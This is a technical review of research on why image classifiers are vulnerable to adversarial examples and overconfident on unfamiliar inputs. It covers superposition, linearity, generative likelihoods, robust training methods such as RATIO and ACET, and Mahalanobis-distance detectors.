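Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic first tested this idea in 2022, in a small model whose features they knew. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 100. They controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When every feature is always active, overlaps constantly cause errors, so the model stores few features, but it can store more when features are rarely active together. They trained 30 models, ranging from one in which every feature was always active to one in which each was active 10% of the time. They then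 changed the inputs by a tenth of their average length, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error.

Models that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. For attacks calculated from the known overlaps, the correlation was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because each feature then interfered with only one other.

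Changing sparsity also changes the data, so it is an imperfect control. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained a second set of models adversarially at the same levels of sparsity. These stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Many of the adversarially trained models also resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

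In these models, adversarial training reduces superposition, but that alone doesn't show that the reduction makes them robust. The models also reconstruct their input rather than classify it, so a successful attack causes a larger reconstruction error, not a wrong label.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second, smaller network is trained to convert the classifier's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Researchers treat each entry in the list as an estimated feature.

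Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained to different strengths. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations that combine fewer overlapping features should be easier to rebuild. They could think of no other explanation, but Shi and colleagues object that the measure has untested confounds. For example, adversarial training also makes networks depend less on fine detail, which might simplify the activations even if the features overlap just as much.

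Attacked pictures also activated more of the estimated features. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step FGSM attack. Interference could cause the increase under PGD, but so could any attack that pushes the activations into a region not covered by the autoencoder's training data.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to vary superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether lowering it makes the network more robust. They could only change robustness and look for signs that superposition had changed.

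A different measurement gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features". If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the count is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing the effective number of features, $F$, by the number of neurons in the layer. Four features with equal shares give an $F$ of 4, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6.

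Adversarial training makes networks more robust, so if superposition causes vulnerability, this training should always lower this ratio. It did in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. With two classes, or in wide networks, the number of effective features often rose. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

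This is a serious problem for the simple version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. The count rises when a network spreads its activation more evenly over the same features, and it doesn't measure how much their directions overlap. A network could hold more features and arrange them so that they do less harm. Bereska and colleagues treat the count as a proxy for comparing networks, not as a literal number of features. For now, the two studies of ResNet-18 suggest opposite conclusions, but they used different training data and proxies.

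### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues studied a classifier's final layer, where the feature directions are the weights for each class, so no autoencoder is needed to find them. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest sum. As with the Squiggles, the experimenters can recompute the correct label after an attack. A linear network has to pass the input through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

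Let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input into the bottleneck, and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads the score of class $c$. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of class $b$ relative to class $a$ by $(w_b-w_a)\cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed length, the most effective change is therefore

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a).$$

The trained networks write the evidence for a class into the bottleneck along nearly the same direction they read it from. The best attack for turning class $a$ into class $b$ therefore changes the evidence for any third class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_b-w_a)$, where $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$. If all class directions are at right angles, this is zero, and the attacker has to change the evidence for $a$ and $b$. If the directions overlap, raising the evidence for $c$ can raise the score of $b$ while the correct label stays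 $a$.

The changes that PGD found closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula holds for any linear classifier, with or without superposition, and PGD follows the gradient. As Shi and colleagues note, the match alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

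The controls are better evidence. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the bottleneck at two dimensions and raised the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. The added difficulty of more classes can't fully explain the drop, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions still scored 87.2%.

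The same geometry may explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap by the same amounts in both networks, and the best attacks are the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated, because training tends to arrange features that are often active together so that they interfere less. With uncorrelated inputs, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every run learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

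The experiments on photographs used vision transformers and other networks with a bottleneck in front of the final layer. An attack that changed a prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Without a bottleneck, strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

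These results describe the form of the attacks better than their cause. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so moving one score almost inevitably moves the others in a predictable way. How often attacks succeed is a separate matter, and it barely depended on the bottleneck:

| Dimensions in the bottleneck (ten classes) | Clean pictures (%) | Corrupted pictures (%) | Attacked pictures (%) |
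|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted pictures follows clean accuracy while accuracy under attack does not. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the superposition account. In the artificial task, a bottleneck as wide as the number of classes eliminated adversarial examples. In the vision transformers, it reduced the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12, but attacks of 2 steps out of 255 still succeeded on most pictures. The remaining vulnerability must come from something other than crowding in the final layer. It could come from interference in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control, or from something else.

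### Sufficient cause or primary cause

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. In the artificial task, superposition created adversarial examples, which disappeared without it. Other networks may be vulnerable for other reasons, such as the wrong labels that Nakkiran's network memorised.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They argue that it can account for everything they know about adversarial examples, including their resemblance to noise, their transfer between networks, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training and the result of Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training set. But non-robust features also explain several of these findings, so accounting for them isn't enough to favour superposition. To support the claim that it is the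 primary cause, somebody would have to remove superposition from a real network and measure how much less vulnerable the network becomes.

The theories may also be partly compatible. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust when its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and fragile when it overlaps with them. They also expect attacks based on interference to leave the data manifold, since natural inputs don't activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. This would fit the success of the pixel attacks on the Squiggles. They don't test either suggestion on photographs.

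### Ordinary mistakes

The best evidence that interference contributes to ordinary errors comes from language models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy model much like the one Gorton and Lewis used. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which leaves the data unchanged. The model stored only the most frequent features when superposition was weak, and its loss came from the features it left out. With strong superposition, it stored all of them, and the loss came from their overlaps.

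If feature $j$ is active and feature $i$ is not, the model's estimate of feature $i$ is still about $v_i\cdot v_j$, which adds about $(v_i\cdot v_j)^2$ to the squared error. When many directions are spread evenly in a space of $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average about $1/m$. Doubling the layer's width should therefore halve this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the final layer fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Shi and colleagues caution that the analysis treats each token as one feature and doesn't measure the intermediate layers. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, which is not quite the same as a classifier's error rate.

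Even if interference causes both adversarial and ordinary errors, reducing superposition may not reduce both. Among toy models of equal width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, because storing a feature with some interference is better than not storing it at all. But in Gorton and Lewis's experiments, models with stronger superposition were more vulnerable to attack. A network that stored fewer features to reduce interference would be harder to attack but would make more ordinary mistakes.

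Extra width avoids this trade-off if the number of features stays the same, so wider networks should do better on both counts. But without adversarial training, larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models also store more features, so the crowding remains.

The evidence is thinner for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues think that classes whose directions lie close together are probably the ones a network tends to confuse, such as cats and dogs. They tested a network that was pretrained on 14 million other images and was almost perfect on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order differed in each training run. This suggests that class similarity shapes both the ordinary confusions and the overlaps between directions, but it doesn't show that the overlaps cause the confusions.

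Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to an intervention. It split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy improved on logical tasks and in several other classifiers, including convolutional networks, and Kong and colleagues attribute this to fewer collisions between features. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the gain may not depend much on which features shared a neuron.

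### Corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs

In the vision transformers, a tighter bottleneck did not make corruption more damaging, as it should have if interference were an important cause of errors on corrupted pictures. Accuracy on the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10-C was between 85% and 87% of clean accuracy at every width, so the narrow networks made more errors on them only because they made more errors in general. These figures average over 15 corruptions, so they could hide an effect on noisy pictures, where we would expect one from the worked example.

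*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to favour a link. The researchers compared ordinary features with two sets of monosemantic features, in which each neuron responds to a single concept. They produced one set by changing how they trained a ResNet-18 and the other by adding a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet-18 that was already trained. They then trained a linear classifier on each of the three sets of features. The classifiers were about equally accurate on clean pictures from ImageNet-100, at 66% to 67%. The two that used monosemantic features did better on noisy pictures and under natural shifts, and their lead grew as the noise got stronger.

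But Zhang and colleagues did not measure superposition, and a neuron can respond to several concepts without it. For example, rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions mixes the features across neurons but creates no overlap between them. The sparse autoencoder also leaves the original network unchanged. It keeps only the strongest entries in its list and drops the rest, which could remove some noise whether or not the features overlap. The experiment is better evidence that reading features sparsely helps than that interference causes the errors.

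Shi and colleagues found no general result in the literature they surveyed showing that superposition improves a network's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs. None of the experiments above tested inputs from new classes. Interference might matter for such inputs, but this is a guess. For example, an image of an otter may activate the features for fur, whiskers and water together, a combination that was rare in training, and the overlaps between features could then add false evidence for "dog".

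## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A network with no otter class cannot label an otter correctly, so its mistake is being confident in any label. If it has three classes, the least misleading output is a probability of one third for each. A network that gives "dog" 35% avoids the mistake that one giving it 99% makes. A shared cause would have to explain both why networks choose the wrong label for some pictures and why they are confident in any label at all for others.

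### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks misclassify adversarial examples, and give confident predictions on inputs unlike the training data, because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

A linear model multiplies each of the $n$ values in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get $w\cdot x$. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ does best by moving each one up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum changes by

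$$w\cdot\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)=\epsilon\,m\,n.$$

The limit on how much each value can change stays the same as pictures get larger, but the total effect grows with $n$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.05 and each value changes by one step out of 255, the attacker shifts the sum by about 0.60, while changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by about 0.01.

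Neural networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack calculated for a linear model should therefore work on neural networks too. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, using a single step that changed each pixel by at most 0.25.

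The same reasoning applies to images of random noise. A linear score keeps growing along any direction that raises it, so it is most extreme far from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise and counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The deep network made this error on 98.35% of the samples. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score for a class falls with distance from stored reference points, made no such errors.

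The RBF network also did better on adversarial examples, but only by being less confident in its mistakes. It still misclassified 55.4% of them, and its average confidence when it did so was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Low confidence is the right response to noise, but a classifier should still recognise a slightly altered 3. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

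Goodfellow and colleagues' own results also limit how much linearity can explain. An exactly linear classifier made errors on only 59.8% of the noise samples, though it should have done worst if linearity were all that mattered. The noise was also unlike any picture, since about two thirds of its values lay outside the range an MNIST pixel can have. And a network can evidently stop giving confident labels to noise and still make ordinary mistakes. When they trained a deep network until it made no errors on this noise, its error rate on ordinary digits did not fall significantly, whereas adversarial training had lowered it.

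### Objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that $w\cdot x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so more pixels give the attacker no relative advantage. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and at both sizes a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel made them misclassify 99% of the digits.

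Enlarging a digit adds pixels but almost no information, so this example shows only that having many dimensions is not enough by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* found that attacks on real photographs did get easier at higher resolution.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of pictures for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use the whole right half. An attacker has to turn that half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

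On their account, a linear classifier becomes vulnerable when its boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. This tilt barely reduces accuracy but brings the boundary close to every picture. Feature B in the earlier two-feature example, which separated the classes well but varied very little, has this effect.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how linear networks are around a picture. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear, apart from an added constant, within each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes where two regions meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated every region that the straight line from a picture to its FGSM adversarial example passes through.

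The lines towards adversarial examples crossed many linear regions, so the network was not linear over that distance. For ordinary networks on one of the two datasets, the median line towards an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a random line of the same length. The gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks.

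A weaker version of the explanation is consistent with this. An attack that takes one gradient step only needs the slope to keep pointing in roughly the right direction, even if it isn't constant, and the success of such attacks suggests that it often does. But a network that is linear around a picture is vulnerable only if its slope there is large compared with the distance between the classes.

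### Confidence far from the data

Linearity explains more of the high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions. Each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. It can change regions only a finite number of times, so it eventually stays in one for good. The logits there are $f(\alpha x)=\alpha Vx+a$, with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$,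 and the softmax converts this into a probability that approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}}=1,$$

where $k$ is the class with the largest logit. Suppose there are two classes with logits 1 and 0, and the constants in $a$ are zero. The top probability is 0.73. Multiplying the input by ten makes the logits 10 and 0 and the top probability 0.99995, although the input contains no new evidence for either class.

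The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region, because the gap between the logits of two classes with identical rows would not grow. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. "Almost any" input excludes inputs where two classes tie exactly, and a randomly chosen input has zero probability of being one of them. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit.

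In RBF networks, by contrast, all logits approach zero far from the training points, and Hein and colleagues prove that the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on the architecture and isn't inherent to classification.

The theorem does not explain why a network confidently labels an otter. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. An otter photograph has the same range of pixel values as a dog photograph and may lie close to the training pictures, where the limit for large $\alpha$ is irrelevant.

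Random noise had to be multiplied by a median factor of 8.1 before a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence. After the values were clipped to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these inputs. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine tenths of the values to the maximum, so these inputs are almost white images with specks.

Hein and colleagues then tried to remove the overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and rewarding equal probabilities for all classes on them. In a stronger version, called ACET, they first searched near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trained on that. The table gives the average top probability of their CIFAR-10 networks. The top probability cannot fall below 0.1 because there are ten classes.

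| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Noise images added | Noise images with a search (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

In the same network, the same treatment sharply reduced confidence on strange-looking inputs such as noise and house numbers, but not at all on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes. For new classes that look familiar, linearity explains the overconfidence less well than Li and colleagues' view that training does not require a network to learn features that would distinguish an unknown animal from a known one.

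Confidence on adversarial examples also fell, from 1.000 to 0.633, although the training included no attacked photographs. This suggests some connection between the two kinds of failure, but lowering confidence in a wrong label doesn't correct it.

### Whether networks fail because they ignore likelihood

A classifier learns which label goes with a picture, $p(y\mid x)$, but not how likely the picture itself is, $p(x)$. This omission is another possible common cause. A system that also modelled $p(x)$ could decline to answer when $p(x)$ was low. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) point out that the same check might also catch adversarial examples if they lie off the data manifold, but they think $p(x)$ is difficult to model well for photographs.

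The proposal cannot explain every error. Many ordinary misclassifications, such as confusing two breeds of dog, involve common pictures. In the experiment with concentric spheres, adversarial examples are as likely as any other point on the same sphere.

The idea seems much more promising for new-class inputs, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that it can fail badly. They trained generative models, which estimate $p(x)$, on one dataset and tested them on another. The model they studied in most detail was Glow, which computes its $p(x)$ exactly. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower number means a more likely picture.

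| Glow trained on | New pictures from the same dataset | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave much higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The difference was about 3,300 bits per picture, summed over 3,072 colour values. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed it. Pictures of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per colour value. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

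Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the pictures vary. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one, and suppose both have the same mean $x_0$. Approximating the model's log-likelihood by a quadratic around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ describe how much each distribution varies in every direction. Near a peak, $\log p$ curves downwards, so its second derivatives are negative. If the unfamiliar pictures also vary less than the training pictures, the two negative signs cancel and the unfamiliar pictures come out as more likely.

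A high likelihood doesn't show that an input is typical of the training data, even if the model has learned the distribution of that data perfectly. Suppose the training data are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Numbers from a curve with the same mean but half the standard deviation stay closer to the peak, so a perfect model rates them as more likely, on average, than the training data.

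The colour values of house-number images do have nearly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 images, and smaller variances. The explanation also implies that making images greyer should raise their likelihood, and it did. But the derivation is a rough approximation, and Nalisnick and colleagues worked it out fully only for a simplified form of Glow. The explanation could plausibly extend to PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder.

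Greying a picture lowers its contrast, which is one of the standard corruptions. A low-contrast picture of a dog may therefore get a higher likelihood than a clear one, even when the classifier mislabels it. Added noise should lower the likelihood because it adds variation. A likelihood check could then score one kind of corrupted input higher than clear pictures and another kind lower.

Nalisnick and colleagues also mention concurrent work that reduced the problem. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich showed a generative model unfamiliar pictures during training, and Choi and Jang used several models together to compute a different score. The first method gives the model information about unfamiliar inputs that the original training data lack.

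### Classifiers that model the input

Likelihood may be an unreliable warning signal, and learning $p(x)$ does not automatically make a classifier's labels robust either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones.

A later design, the joint energy-based model (JEM), uses the classifier's logits to define $p(x)$ as proportional to $\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. Training raises $p(x)$ for real pictures while also teaching the labels. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) compared one version, JEM-0, with an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Under attacks of length up to 0.5, JEM-0 classified 40.5% of pictures correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly.

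However, its accuracy on clean images was 92.8%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary network. It was also worse at separating CIFAR-10 from other datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.750 against 0.942. If ignoring $p(x)$ caused all these errors, modelling it should have reduced them all.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Augustin and colleagues used an already trained JEM-0, so other differences in training may contribute to the result. They also scored it by its highest class probability rather than its estimate of $p(x)$. The comparison still shows that an energy-based classifier can become more resistant to attack while remaining overconfident on unfamiliar images.

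### Robust training on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Augustin and colleagues' own method, RATIO, treats the two failures together. It searches for the worst small change around training pictures and also around pictures from elsewhere, and it minimises the sum

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(e_y,\hat p(z))\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(\mathbf 1/K,\hat p(z))\Big].$$

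Here $\hat p(z)$ is the network's list of probabilities, $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct label, and $\mathbf 1/K$ divides it equally among the $K$ classes. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, with weight $\lambda$, trains the network to spread probability evenly across the classes for inputs around every unfamiliar picture. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar pictures came from a collection of 80 million small images.

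Augustin and colleagues also trained networks with only parts of this objective. Outlier exposure trains on unfamiliar pictures without searching around them. Their version of ACET searches around unfamiliar pictures but trains normally on familiar ones. The last column of the table shows results when an attacker could change each unfamiliar picture by a length of up to 1 to raise the network's confidence.

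| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average confidence, unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, unfamiliar pictures | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.620 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.319 | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 0.391 | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 0.558 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
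| RATIO, limit 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 0.319 | 0.956 | 0.836 |

With a smaller limit of 0.25 around the familiar pictures, RATIO matched the attack resistance of adversarial training (70.5%) and kept a clean accuracy of 93.5%. The test pictures came from different datasets than the 80 million pictures did, but a collection that large probably contains many similar ones, so the results may not hold for truly new inputs. RATIO reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100, from 81.5% with ordinary training to 74.4% or 69.2%, depending on the limit.

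The partial objectives are better evidence of separate causes than the need for a second term. The first term rewards the correct label, and an otter has none, so the experimenter has to specify the desired output for otters separately, whatever mechanism produces the errors. Outlier exposure halved the network's confidence on unfamiliar pictures but didn't make it resistant to attack on familiar ones. Adversarial training made it resistant but left it nearly as confident on unfamiliar pictures as before, and worse at telling them apart from familiar ones. Confident answers to unfamiliar pictures and sensitivity to tiny changes are therefore at least partly separate faults.

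Some of the benefit of the search transfers to kinds of pictures it was not used on. The ACET network never trained on attacked pictures of the ten classes, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly. Adversarial training raised the AUROC on attacked unfamiliar pictures from 0.016 to 0.574. Both methods reward outputs that stay constant when a picture changes slightly, and this stability seems to extend beyond the training pictures. Augustin and colleagues suggest that RATIO's second term also works like additional training data, which could explain part of its advantage over adversarial training.

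The transfer is much weaker on larger photographs. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, ACET gave 6.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.7% for adversarial training against attacks of the same size. Adversarial training also made overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures slightly worse there, raising average confidence from 0.68 to 0.75.

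## One linear detector for all four kinds

Retraining a network can show whether the same change in training affects two kinds of error. A detector leaves the network unchanged and tests the weaker claim that the errors share a signature. If they do, a single measurement on the network should flag all of them.

### Confidence as a warning

The simplest candidate is the maximum softmax probability, the value a classifier gives its top label. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often it is higher for a correct case than for an error, a rate known as the AUROC. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.93 for misclassifications, 0.95 for photographs of scenes and 0.97 for images of pure Gaussian noise. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, which made about four times as many mistakes, the AUROC for misclassifications was 0.87.

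The score can rank inputs well even though the probabilities are far too high, as long as correct cases usually get higher values than errors. The CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 80%, and an MNIST network gave noise images 91%.

The score also worked on text, though not in every test. For a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the score detected labelling mistakes with an AUROC of 0.96 but told blog text from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 0.61. Blog prose resembles newspaper prose, so the program probably labelled most of the blog words correctly. If so, the score did poorly at recognising blogs because they caused few errors.

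### Distance from the training classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both kinds of input in their title. Theirs measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Let $f(x)$ be the activations in the penultimate layer, $\mu_c$ their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how much the features vary within the classes. The score is

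$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If the features normally vary by 1 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, a deviation of 2 along the first adds 4 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.3 along the second adds 9.

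Lee and colleagues computed this score at several layers and combined the results with one weight per layer. They also moved each picture a small step in the direction that raises its score, which helped separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combined score detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.899 for the maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.999 on four kinds of attack against the same network.

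However, they fitted the layer weights separately for each pair of datasets and each attack, using examples of the inputs the detector was meant to catch. The results therefore come from many detectors that share a formula. Fitting the weights on one kind of error and testing them on another is a better test of a shared signature. Lee and colleagues fitted weights on FGSM examples and applied them to unfamiliar pictures. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) repeated the method with weights fitted on house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for ResNets. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

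| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Weights fitted on the same collection | Weights fitted on FGSM | Weights fitted on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.861 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.982 | 0.879 | 0.584 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.982 | 0.823 | 0.434 |

Weights fitted on adversarial examples worked better on these unfamiliar photographs than weights fitted on other unfamiliar pictures. House numbers seem to be an unusually poor choice for fitting the weights, since weights fitted on Tiny ImageNet gave 0.984 on LSUN for the CIFAR-100 network. Still, the transfer from attacks to unfamiliar pictures is evidence that the two leave similar traces in a network. The traces also differ between attacks. On a network trained to read house numbers, weights fitted on FGSM gave only 0.722 against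 DeepFool, an attack that searches for a nearby boundary, compared with 0.957 for weights fitted on DeepFool.

A shared trace may have little to do with why the label is wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's final features by how much the training pictures vary along them. A classifier that used only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, as accurate as one that used all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But those 503 directions were better than the top nine for detecting pictures of house numbers. Distance along them had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for distance along the top nine and 0.939 for the full distance.

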